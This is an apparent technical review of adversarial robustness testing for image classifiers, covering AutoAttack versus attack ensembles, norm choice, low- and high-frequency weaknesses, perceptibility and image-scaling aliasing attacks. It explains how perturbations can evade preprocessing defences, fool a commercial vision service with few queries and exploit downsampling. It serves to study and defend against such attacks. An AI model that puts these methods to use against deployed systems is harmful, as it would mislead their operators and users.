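For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of test images and proved that none exists for the rest, so the exact worst-case robustness is 95.62%. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested, they found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did. The attack therefore overestimated these networks' robustness, although none was designed to hide its gradients.

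### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

The networks at the top of RobustBench are much larger than these, so evaluators compare attacks with one another instead. In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, did this for 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. They used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. If d(x) is the smallest distance that any attack finds for image x, then robust accuracy at every budget follows from a single set of results:

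ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε.

Images that the model already misclassifies have a distance of zero. Because d(x) is never smaller than the true minimum, the whole curve is an upper bound.

To build an ensemble, they started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack improved the curve most per unit of computation. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13, with up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. At AutoAttack's standard budgets, the test models' robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower against the ensembles than against AutoAttack under L2, and 0.6 points lower under L1, a norm that adds up the sizes of all the changes. Under L∞ it was 0.2 points higher, so AutoAttack was slightly stronger there.

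AutoAttack and the ensemble disagreed more when they attacked a model under a norm it had not been trained for. One ImageNet model trained for L∞ kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack's L2 attack but only 15.5% under the ensemble's. When Scionis and colleagues ran both methods on a norm the model had been trained for, the results never differed by more than one percentage point.

This is good evidence that AutoAttack finds most of what gradient attacks can find on adversarially trained models, but it doesn't show how far both methods are from the worst case. The ensembles contain only gradient attacks, one of them a modified Auto-PGD, so they partly share AutoAttack's weaknesses. Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients. RobustBench would reject the multi-resolution defence for its randomness, which may help explain why RobustBench's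 leading scores hold up better.

Rankings on these curves also depend on the budget, ε. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places as ε varied. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places. But only one pair of models changed order under L∞ beyond the usual budget. Most of the other L∞ changes probably occur at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

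Scionis and colleagues suggest saving computation by rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an older model's curve after 12,000, because further attacks can only lower the new model's curve. The new model will therefore score below the older model's current estimate, but its worst-case robustness may not be lower than the older model's, since a better attack might lower the older model's curve too.

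### Weak search or only one norm?

Results from four of the CIFAR-10 models separate search error from the effect of testing only one norm. Each pair of figures gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, then under the 12,000-pass ensemble.

| Norm used in training | L∞, ε = 8/255 | L2, ε = 0.5 | L1, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 67.8% / 67.8% | 71.1% / 70.3% | 11.3% / 10.4% |
| L2 | 44.1% / 44.0% | 77.1% / 77.1% | 43.1% / 43.6% |
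| L1 | 35.5% / 35.7% | 62.2% / 62.2% | 52.0% / 51.7% |
| All three | 35.5% / 36.0% | 58.9% / 58.9% | 41.3% / 40.3% |

For these models, changing the attack alters a score by at most one point, while changing the norm can alter it by more than 50. The choice of which perturbations to allow therefore matters far more than how hard the attack searches among them.

The first model's score of 67.8% is valid, but only for L∞ perturbations. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker switch twelve colour values from 0 to 1, which has an L2 norm of about 3.5. The largest possible L∞ perturbation at 8/255 changes all 3,072 values slightly and has an L2 norm of about 1.7. The L1 set therefore contains perturbations that are both larger in L2 norm and more concentrated. The 57-point difference is a problem only if someone reads the L∞ score as a measure of general robustness.

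*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, April 2026) tested ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 under several norms. Average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower than accuracy under L∞, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results that gap is 11.2 points.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 23.5-point figure. Talluri lists several budgets for each norm but doesn't make clear which ones produced the average, and gives 23.5 points as both the mean drop for ten models and the drop for the leading one. Talluri also lists few attacks, with only one for L1, the weakest norm. If that attack is weak, the drop would look smaller than it is.

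Results from Scionis and colleagues suggest the drop can be much larger. Eleven of their CIFAR-10 models were trained only for L∞ and kept some robust accuracy. At an L1 budget of 12, their accuracy averaged 51 points lower than under L∞. L1 was a weak point for such models in both studies, but the size of the gap depends on the L1 budget, and the L∞ budget of 8/255 has no natural L1 equivalent.

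Talluri's software also tests for gradient masking by measuring the average size of the loss gradient and warning if it exceeds 0.1. The rounded checkerboard classifier would pass this test because its gradient is zero. Two further checks, one of which compares gradient attacks with gradient-free attacks, might catch it.

### Is any of the gap tied to fine detail?

No one has shown that any of these gaps is linked to a particular band of spatial frequencies. The studies group perturbations by attack or norm, not by spatial frequency.

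The changes that improved the attack on the multi-resolution defence don't suggest that the earlier attack missed a particular frequency band. Replacing CrossMax and averaging over random draws both give the attack a better gradient, but neither lets it use new frequencies. The difference between L1 and L∞ doesn't look like a difference in frequency either. Changing a single pixel adds every spatial frequency equally, so the most extreme L1 perturbations are distinctive because they concentrate on a few pixels.

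A gap limited to fine detail is still possible. Suppose a classifier's output oscillates rapidly as the amount of a checkerboard pattern in the image changes, but varies smoothly in every other direction. A gradient attack would then search well except at the highest spatial frequency, where the rapid oscillation (high function frequency) would make it miss a weakness.

One could look for perturbations that AutoAttack misses by taking the images it fails to break and running attacks restricted to particular frequency bands, within the same perturbation budget. If most successes came from high-frequency bands, and bands of equal size at lower frequencies produced few, this would link AutoAttack's search error to high frequencies.

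A weaker test can't support claims about robustness to fine detail. *The Shape of Events* (September 2026) describes a network trained partly on the predictions of another network, which had learned from event-camera data. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they emphasise edges. The new network was more accurate than an ordinary one under random high-frequency noise, and under FGSM and ten-step PGD with budgets of up to 1/255. The paper limits its adversarial claims to these budgets and does not use AutoAttack.

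The noise result concerns fine detail, but random noise hardly tests the worst case. The PGD result is closer to a worst-case test but doesn't isolate fine detail, because PGD can use any frequency. On ImageNet, the dataset used here, the low and middle frequencies often do the most damage. The PGD scores are also upper bounds from a short search, so a stronger attack could lower them and change the order of the two networks. The drop could be large, because in the detection experiments of Lorenz and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on almost every image at the same budget.

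## Which frequency bands stay weak in adversarially trained models?

Adversarial training makes an image classifier much less sensitive to high frequencies (fine detail), but it helps less against low frequencies (gradual changes across the image). The perturbations that still fool the trained classifier therefore tend to have lower spatial frequencies than those that fool an ordinary one. So a robustness test could also miss low-frequency perturbations.

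The shift probably occurs because fine detail in photographs is faint. An attack within a norm budget can overwrite it completely but can only slightly alter the broad pattern of light and shade, so a network trained on such attacks gains little from relying on fine detail.

### Heat maps and corruptions

In 2019, Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. In their heat maps, the adversarially trained network made far fewer errors on higher-frequency perturbations and somewhat more on those at the very lowest frequencies. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network on images corrupted by noise and most blurs, but less accurate on images with fog or contrast changes. The table shows some of these accuracies, averaged over five levels of corruption severity. The last two columns show how far each network's accuracy dropped from its accuracy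 on clean images.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Loss from clean, ordinary | Loss from clean, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | – | – |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 39.5 | 7.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 6.3 | 14.6 |

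Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise from 68% to 83% but lowered it under fog from 90% to 73%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 9 points, which accounts for some of the drop on corrupted images and all of the drop under brightness changes. Under contrast changes, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy is smaller for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions for which adversarial training widened this gap.

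These results are therefore weaker evidence of a general low-frequency weakness than they seem from the raw accuracies. But averaging over severities may hide some of that weakness. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which adversarial training cut accuracy from 86% to 55% under the most severe contrast change.

The measured effect of adversarial training also depends on the summary score. Adversarial training raised average accuracy over all the corruptions from 77% to 81%, but it raised the mean corruption error, a standard score for which lower is better, from 100 to 108. That score divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, so the rise in brightness errors from 5% to 13% of images more than doubled the ratio for brightness, although it affected few images.

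In another test, Yin and colleagues added random noise confined to the nine lowest frequencies, with an L2 norm of 8 in each colour channel. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Clean images again complicate the comparison, because the adversarially trained network misclassified 13% of them and the ordinary network only 4%. The noise also typically changed each pixel by about 64/255, eight times the usual L∞ budget, so a network can fail this test and still be robust to every low-frequency perturbation within that budget.

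Networks can also shift towards low frequencies when trained without an attack. Yin and colleagues trained a third network on images with random Gaussian noise, and its accuracy was 92% under shot noise but only 72% under fog and 57% under contrast changes. This fits the faint-detail explanation, since random noise can also hide the fine detail in a photograph while leaving the broad pattern visible.

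### The perturbations that still work

Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against their adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs. They suggest that this may be why the gradients of adversarially trained networks often look like recognisable shapes. Researchers who generate images to visualise what a network has learned also favour low frequencies, because this makes the images more recognisable.

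In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network becomes robust by relying on low frequencies. They used three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, one trained only on images with frequencies above about 8 cycles removed, and one with adversarial training.

| Training | Accuracy on complete images | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
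|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Low-pass images only | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 78.6% | 51.7% |

The second and third networks both classify images almost entirely by their low frequencies, but only the third is robust. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. A network can ignore high frequencies and still respond far too strongly to small low-frequency changes, as Zhang and colleagues' low-pass ImageNet network did.

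The adversarially trained network also used the low frequencies differently. It classified 58% of images correctly when they contained nothing above about 4 cycles, compared with 45% for the network trained on low-pass images and 18% for the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues think adversarial training teaches a network to recognise outlines that survive both heavy blurring and small perturbations.

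They also filtered finished PGD perturbations before adding them to the images. The low-frequency part of the perturbation caused most of the accuracy loss in the adversarially trained CIFAR networks. On TinyImageNet, the high-frequency part still caused some of the loss.

Results with random noise were similar. Bu, Huang and Cui (*Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, 2023) passed noise through low-pass filters of different widths and added it to images. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors from noise that included high frequencies, but hardly changed the errors from very low-frequency noise. However, their formula doesn't restore the noise to its original strength after filtering, so the low-frequency noise was also weaker. If it caused few errors in the ordinary network, adversarial training had little room to reduce them.

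### Low-frequency attacks on the NeurIPS 2017 defences

The strongest claim about low-frequency weakness comes from *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019). Its experiments used defences from a competition at NeurIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. The four best entries all put a preprocessing step in front of a group of classifiers that included the same adversarially trained ImageNet network. The preprocessors were:

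- a trained denoiser, which came first in the competition
- random resizing and padding
- a combination of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations
- a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

The researchers attacked the adversarially trained network, both alone and behind each preprocessor, and NasNet, a strong network without a defence. They used PGD with momentum, in which each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps. The budget was 16/255, or 32/255 when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. To restrict the attack to low frequencies, they kept a 128×128 block of the 299×299 DCT coefficients, or 18.3% of them. They ran each attack on 1,000 images.

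With a single step, the low-frequency attack fooled the adversarially trained network more often than the unrestricted attack did. With ten steps, the two were about equally successful, except that the low-frequency attack did better when it had to produce a particular label. Against NasNet, restricting the attack to low frequencies made it weaker. Masks of the same size that kept high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies did worse than the low-frequency mask, so the smaller search space doesn't explain the low-frequency attack's success.

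The preprocessors gave almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations. The researchers computed these perturbations on the adversarially trained network without a preprocessor, then tested them with each preprocessor added. The attack succeeded as often against the winning denoiser as it did with no denoiser.

Low-frequency perturbations computed on other networks also transferred better to the defended networks. When those other networks were adversarially trained, the perturbations fooled the defended networks almost as often as they fooled NasNet. The advantage disappeared when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, or when neither the source nor the target network had a defence.

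The paper concludes that the defences were robust only to high-frequency perturbations. This is convincing for the preprocessors, especially the denoiser and the median filter, which remove grain but leave slow changes in brightness. It is less convincing for the adversarially trained network. Ten unrestricted attack steps consistently fooled it, so it wasn't robust to the full set of perturbations at that budget either. The one-step result shows only that low-frequency perturbations were easier to find.

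The low-frequency perturbations were also visible at 16/255, though they didn't change what the image appeared to show. That budget is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and the defences are now nine years old.

### What the CIFAR-10 result rules out

The same attack had no advantage on CIFAR-10. The researchers ran ten steps of PGD at 8/255 against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, restricting the perturbation to smaller and smaller blocks of low frequencies.

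| Block of frequencies kept | Share of all frequencies | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (no restriction) | 100% | 54.6% |
| 24×24 | 56% | 48.1% |
| 16×16 | 25% | 46.4% |
| 8×8 | 6% | 37.0% |
| 4×4 | 1.6% | 26.5% |

The paper takes this as a sign that CIFAR-10 images are too small to have a rich enough spectrum. But the table doesn't show that the network is robust at low frequencies. The success rates appear to include the 12.9% of images that the network misclassified without an attack. If so, the unrestricted attack increased the error rate by about 42 percentage points. An attack limited to the lowest quarter of the frequencies produced 80% of that increase, and one limited to the lowest 1.6% produced about a third.

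Low frequencies are therefore a major weakness of this network, even though restricting the attack to them doesn't improve it. Determining whether they are the main weakness would also require the success rate for an equally large block of high frequencies. Huang and colleagues' filtered perturbations suggest that this rate would be lower.

### Fewer queries for attackers without gradients

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients has to query the model instead, and needs more queries when there are more directions to try. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2019), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restricted existing query-based attacks to low frequencies, which cut the number of queries by a factor of two to four. They could also get past defences that transform the image, without knowing the model or the defence, and fooled Google's Cloud Vision service with few queries.

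Needing fewer queries matters for security because a service may charge for queries or limit their number. But the reduction in queries only measures how quickly an attacker finds a perturbation that works. High-frequency perturbations could take twice as many queries to find as low-frequency ones and still be just as damaging.

### Training against a chosen band

If ordinary adversarial training leaves networks vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, a natural remedy is to train on those perturbations. Two experiments that tried this seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues trained a network on fog noise, and it became less accurate under real fog. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on perturbations that an attack had optimised within a chosen frequency band, and these networks became more robust to attacks in that band.

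One difference is that adversarial training searches for the most damaging direction at every update, while fog noise is random and so rarely points in that direction.

The studies also differ in how they tested their networks, which probably matters more. Maiya and colleagues tested their networks on the kind of perturbation they had trained on, while Yin and colleagues trained on noise and tested on fog. According to its heat map, the fog-noise network did become more robust to single waves in the low-frequency band, but this robustness didn't carry over to fog, whose waves line up in a particular way.

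Random noise also approximates an attack better in a small frequency band than in a large one. Against a linear classifier, random noise over all 1,024 frequencies of a 32×32 image has about 1/32 of the effect of the best perturbation of the same length. If both are limited to the 49 frequencies with at most three cycles in each direction, the fraction rises to about 1/√49, or 1/7. This may be why fog noise helped against single waves without any search.

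One could separate the two differences by training a network on optimised low-frequency perturbations and testing it on fog. If accuracy under fog still fell, the search would not be the problem. In that case, a defender who cares about fog would do better to train on a wide range of image changes. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy to 95% under fog and 78% under shot noise, although they had removed its brightness and contrast operations. They did not test whether it helps against attacks.

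### More recent models

Later work confirms that robust networks rely mainly on low frequencies, but it is less clear how weak they still are at those frequencies. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. To measure low-frequency bias, they removed high frequencies from the test images and divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on the originals, then averaged this ratio over several cutoffs. They measured high-frequency bias the same way, but removed low frequencies instead.

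Across all 48 networks, those with a stronger low-frequency bias were more robust to PGD. Among the adversarially trained networks, however, robustness rose with this bias up to a point and then fell. The most robust networks had almost no high-frequency bias. These biases measure which frequencies a network can use to recognise an image, so we can't infer from them which frequencies an attacker can use to fool it. Huang and colleagues' low-pass network had an extreme low-frequency bias but no robustness.

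Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the benefit of low-frequency bias to attacks on ImageNet networks tending to use high frequencies. But Maiya and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies were the most damaging on ImageNet. Low-frequency bias and robustness may instead be correlated because adversarial training produces both. The adversarially trained networks had nearly identical training settings apart from the attack, so it is hard to say whether too much low-frequency bias is itself harmful.

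Bu and colleagues gave an adversarially trained ResNet-18 a module that weakens the high frequencies in its internal features, and varied the cutoff. On CIFAR-10, going from the weakest filter they tried to the strongest raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 50.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.6% to 80.3%.

In 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found the same general pattern with newer methods. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, which generates images by learning to remove noise. PGD perturbations against this classifier had a smaller share of their strength at high frequencies than those against an ordinary network, and resembled those against an adversarially trained network. However, the classifier resisted only small perturbations and needed adversarial training to become competitive.

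The researchers then trained robust classifiers to match the diffusion model's features as well as to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, this raised a vision Transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.0%. When they instead matched the features of a network trained to classify noisy images, sensitivity to middle and high frequencies increased, and a smaller network's robust accuracy fell from 63.4% without any matching to 62.6%.

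Current robust models therefore still seem to be most sensitive at low frequencies. They are much less sensitive overall than an ordinary network, but AutoAttack still lowered the Transformer's accuracy by 23 points, from 95.1% on clean images. The 2026 spectra can't show how many of those points come from low frequencies, because each spectrum has its own scale from 0 to 1. Attacks on these models that are restricted to frequency bands of equal size would measure this directly.

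### Does an unrestricted attack find low-frequency perturbations?

An L∞ or L2 budget already permits low-frequency perturbations. If S is the allowed set and B contains the perturbations in a low band, then for any input

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over S ∩ B ≤ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over S.

Restricting an attack to low frequencies can therefore never make the true worst case worse. It can only help an attack that searches the full set badly. (The inequality says nothing about perturbations outside S. Dense fog changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a network can have a high AutoAttack score and still fail in fog.)

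Restricting an attack to low frequencies can help it greatly when it takes few steps. Suppose the gradient at each pixel is the sum of a steady part of size 1, which is the same across a large patch, and random variation with a standard deviation of 3. The sign of the gradient then matches the sign of the steady part at about 63% of pixels, so a single FGSM step moves the image only 26% as far in the steady direction as it could. If the attacker first averages the gradient over 8×8 blocks, the standard deviation of the random variation falls from 3 to 3/8, and the signs match at more than 99% of pixels. An unrestricted attack can achieve something similar by taking many steps, if the random variation changes from step to step while the steady part remains.

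This would explain why the low-frequency attack on the 2017 network had an advantage after one step but not after ten. The CIFAR-10 experiment, which also used ten steps, found no advantage either. Huang and colleagues give more direct evidence. Their PGD attack had no frequency restriction, but its perturbations moved to low frequencies when the network was weak there. AutoAttack runs for far more than ten steps, so it probably finds most of the damaging low-frequency perturbations against adversarially trained networks. Its gradient-free part, Square Attack, may help too, because the large uniform patches it adds have much of their strength at low frequencies.

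The most recent result that might suggest otherwise comes from Kouni and colleagues, who tested a new frequency-based attack on RobustBench models in 2026. The attack builds perturbations from Gabor patterns, which are short stretches of a wave confined to one part of the image. Its success rate was almost identical to AutoAttack's when it attacked a model directly, but its perturbations worked more often when they were computed on one model and tried on another. On robust ImageNet models, they transferred 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.9% for AutoAttack. On robust CIFAR-100 models, the figures were 85.1% and 44.4%.

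But the two attacks had different allowed sets. Kouni and colleagues replaced the L∞ limit with an ellipsoid of the same volume, and in thousands of dimensions, sets of equal volume can allow perturbations of very different sizes. For a 32×32 colour image and a budget of 8/255, even a plain L2 ball of the same volume has a radius of about 0.84, so an attacker could change a single colour value by 27 times the L∞ limit. The ellipsoid stretches this ball in some directions and shrinks it in others.

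The same experiments included Zhang and colleagues' F-PGD, which also works with frequencies but stays within the L∞ limit. Its perturbations transferred 32.1% of the time on the robust ImageNet models and 46.0% on the CIFAR-100 ones, both less than two percentage points above AutoAttack's rates. The large gain in transfer therefore probably comes from the new set of allowed perturbations, or from the Gabor patterns in particular, and not from low-frequency perturbations that AutoAttack had missed.

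## Which high-frequency changes fall outside the standard tests?

Even a perfect search of the usual norm budget would leave two kinds of fine-detail change untested. Some fine patterns exceed the budget but are still hard to see. Others exist only in the original image and turn into a different pattern when a system shrinks the image before classifying it. ("High-frequency" refers to spatial frequency throughout this section.)

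### How well people see fine patterns

To measure contrast sensitivity, vision scientists show people a pattern at different levels of contrast and find the level at which viewers detect it half the time. A viewer's contrast sensitivity is one divided by this threshold, and the contrast sensitivity function gives the sensitivity at each spatial frequency. According to *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, human sensitivity peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree of the visual field. It is lower for broad gradients and falls steeply for very fine stripes.

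On a typical modern screen, with 64 pixels per degree, a 224-pixel photograph spans 3.5 degrees. At that size, people are best at seeing patterns of roughly 14 to 21 cycles per image. The finest pattern the photograph can hold has 112 cycles per image, or 32 cycles per degree, which people see poorly.

An L∞ budget ignores these differences. A wave with an amplitude of 8/255 on a mid-grey background has a contrast of 8/127.5, or about 6%. Suppose a viewer's threshold is 1% near the peak and 20% for the finest stripes. The viewer would then see the middle-frequency wave easily but miss the fine one, whose amplitude could rise to about 25/255, three times the budget, before it became visible. (This assumes that the light from the screen is proportional to the pixel value. On real screens the contrast is usually higher, which leaves less room.)

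The size of the image on the screen also affects whether people can see a fine pattern. When a 32×32 CIFAR-10 photograph is enlarged to span 4 degrees of the viewer's visual field, its finest stripes are at 4 cycles per degree, the frequency people see best. A fine pattern can therefore go unseen in a large photograph but not in an enlarged thumbnail.

The background also affects what people notice. Grain that stands out against a clear sky may disappear among leaves, even at the same frequency and strength. The contrast sensitivity function describes patterns on a plain background, so it doesn't capture this effect.

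### Attacks designed to be hard to see

In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) built SSAH, an attack that puts its changes into edges and texture. It pushes the network's internal features for the altered image away from those of the original and towards those of a very different image. A penalty discourages changes to the low-frequency part, which they extract with a Haar wavelet transform, in effect replacing each 2×2 block of pixels with its average. A checkerboard perturbation averages to zero in every such block, so the penalty doesn't limit its strength.

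The comparison of SSAH with other attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. FID, one of the measures of how visible the changes are, is the distance between the features that another network computes for the original and perturbed images. Low-frequency distortion is the average change in the low-frequency part of the images. All the attacks below succeeded on at least 96% of images.

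| Attack | Largest pixel change | FID | Low-frequency distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 45.5 | 17.4 |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 77.5 | 30.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | about 10/255 | 12.1 | 0.7 |
| AdvDrop | about 15/255 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| PerC-AL | about 31/255 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| SSAH | about 3/255 | 3.9 | 0.06 |

AdvDrop removes information from the image, and PerC-AL limits the change in perceived colour. Both exceed the 8/255 limit, yet they have much lower FIDs than PGD and AutoAttack, which stay within it. If FID is a good guide to visibility, then the largest pixel change is a poor one. Luo and colleagues say that FID generally agrees with human judgement, but it is calculated using a neural network, not viewers' ratings.

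The comparison is also uneven, because PGD and AutoAttack change most pixels by most of the allowed amount, whether or not they need to. The reported L2 norms are 55 for PGD and 4.4 for PerC-AL, though these may be squared norms, since an L∞ budget of 8/255 can't produce an L2 norm above about 12 on a 224×224 colour image. Much of the difference in FID could therefore come from the total amount of change.

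Restricting SSAH to fine detail barely reduced its success rate. It succeeded on 98.0% of images with the low-frequency penalty and 98.6% without it. The attack's changes stayed well inside the usual budget because an ordinary network is so fragile that larger ones weren't needed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that damaging fine patterns exist outside the budget.

Adversarially trained networks are a harder test. Luo and colleagues used SSAH to attack two kinds, with a limit of 8/255. It lowered the accuracy of networks trained with feature scattering, a defence from 2019, from 90.0% to 60.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 4.9% on CIFAR-100. Against TRADES, which they consider more robust, it lowered accuracy only from 84.9% to about 78.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.9% to 49.2% on CIFAR-100. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench loses 20 points under AutoAttack at the same limit.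 One would expect the weak result against TRADES if adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail.

Measuring the visibility gap would require repeating the attack on adversarially trained networks without the 8/255 limit and asking people whether they notice the changes. Yin and colleagues' 2019 heat maps suggest the gap may be modest, because the adversarially trained network was far more robust than the ordinary one to fine waves well above the usual budget. But heat maps involve no search for the worst perturbation, and these used 32×32 images.

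### Is fine detail the best place to hide?

Another way to hide a perturbation is to make it resemble the photograph. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes IFAP, an attack that Yoshida and Okuda published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. IFAP uses the model's gradients to create a perturbation, then adjusts its strength at each frequency to follow the image's spectrum. Since photographs are strongest at low frequencies, the perturbation should be mostly low-frequency too.

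Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, everyday objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. Their evaluation included a new measure, the cosine similarity between the spectra of the perturbation and the image. A high score partly reflects the attack's design, which matches the two spectra. Doshisha University reports that IFAP preserved structure and texture better than existing attacks, and that JPEG compression and blurring weakened it less. The university's announcement gives no results for adversarially trained networks.

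People who design perturbations to protect photographs from misuse also have reasons to avoid high-frequency detail. *SRAP* (2026), which concerns protection against face-swapping software, warns that a perturbation with a small L∞ norm can still be visible. In one of its tests, the 50 strongest components of a perturbation contained 83% of its energy, and 93% of the remaining energy was high-frequency. A designer can therefore remove much of a perturbation's high-frequency detail and keep most of its energy.

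Compression also weakens high-frequency changes more than low-frequency ones. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), on protecting photographs from deepfake software, found that JPEG at quality 50 preserved only 56.5% of high-frequency energy but at least 95% of low-frequency energy, so its method favours low and middle frequencies. But losing 43.5% of the energy lowers the amplitude by only about a quarter, so an attacker who isn't bound by a norm budget might be able to compensate with a stronger pattern.

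### What multimodal models can see

A fine pattern is most dangerous if the model responds to it and people don't see it. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* compared human vision with eight open models that take both images and text. The researchers showed each model 256×256 images of noise confined to one frequency band, at 160 levels of contrast from 0 to 0.8, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. They varied the question in 25 ways. To the share of "yes" answers at contrast c, they fitted the curve

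P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β),

where α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P(c) is one half. A threshold of 0.02, for example, means a sensitivity of 50.

No model matched both the shape and the overall level of the human sensitivity curve. Correlation with that curve ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high frequencies. The higher sensitivity is worrying because a pattern might affect those models at a contrast too low for people to notice.

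These curves are less precise than they look. The fitted formula assumes that a model never answers "yes" to a blank image, so a model that tends to answer "yes" could appear more sensitive to contrast than it is. Rewording the question also changed some models' answers considerably. The experiment can't measure sensitivities above about 200 well because the contrast rises in steps of about 0.005.

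The researchers added noise from different frequency bands to photographs from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes and tested two InternVL3 models on them. Each model's accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands to which that model was most sensitive. The researchers call this noise adversarial, but it is random, so we can infer little from the result about how much damage an optimised high-frequency pattern could do.

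### A pattern that changes frequency

Benchmarks usually resize a photograph to the network's input size before perturbing it. A deployed system receives the original and resizes it itself, so an attacker can perturb the photograph before it is resized.

Suppose a system receives an image 896 pixels wide and shrinks it to 224 by keeping every fourth pixel. The original can hold vertical stripes of up to 448 cycles across its width, but the small image can hold only 112. Stripes of 300 cycles don't simply disappear. At the kept pixels, which we can number j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, their brightness follows

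cos(2π · 300 · 4j/896) = cos(2π · 300j/224) = cos(2π · 76j/224).

The last step works because 300 cycles is 224 more than 76, which adds exactly one full cycle between neighbouring kept pixels. The network therefore receives stripes of 76 cycles at full strength. The same aliasing occurs inside convolutional networks when they shrink an image between layers.

On a screen with 64 pixels per degree, the original spans 14 degrees and its stripes are at about 21 cycles per degree, which people see poorly. Enlarging the small image to the same width would put its stripes at 5.4 cycles per degree, close to the frequency people see best.

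Shrinking an image can turn a fine pattern into a uniform change in brightness. Stripes of 224 cycles repeat every four pixels, so if the kept pixels all fall on bright stripes, the whole small image becomes brighter. Fine detail in a large photograph can therefore become the lowest frequencies in the network's input, where adversarially trained networks are still relatively weak.

Filtering before downsampling reduces this effect. The table shows the amplitude that remains after keeping every fourth pixel and after averaging each group of four, as a percentage of the original.

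| Cycles in the original | Cycles in the small image | Keeping every fourth pixel | Averaging four pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 76 | 100% | 83% |
| 224 | 0 | up to 100% | 0% |
| 300 | 76 | 100% | 25% |
| 400 | 48 | 100% | 16% |

Averaging weakens the 300-cycle stripes far more than genuine 76-cycle stripes, though it doesn't remove them. If the 300-cycle stripes had an amplitude of 24/255 in the original, they would reach the network at about 6/255, which is within the usual benchmark budget of 8/255. Without averaging, they would reach it at the full 24/255, three times the budget.

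Resizing creates a gap when changes are large at the pixels the system uses but hard to see in the full photograph. If no pixel of the original changes by more than 8/255, averaging or dropping pixels can't produce a larger change in the small image, though resizing methods that use negative weights can enlarge it slightly.

### Attacks on image scaling

In *Seeing is not believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) produced images that appear to show one thing at full size and another when scaled down. A classifier may correctly label the small image, but a person saw a different one at full size. Even a network with perfect worst-case robustness would therefore give the wrong answer for the original.

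Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to scaling methods that ignore most of the original pixels. If a method shrinks an image by a factor β in each direction and computes each new pixel from a window σ pixels wide, it uses at most

(σ/β)²

of the original pixels, as long as the windows don't overlap. For a fourfold reduction, simply copying the nearest pixel uses about 6% of the original. Bilinear scaling with a two-pixel window uses at most 25%. At an eightfold reduction that falls to about 6% as well.

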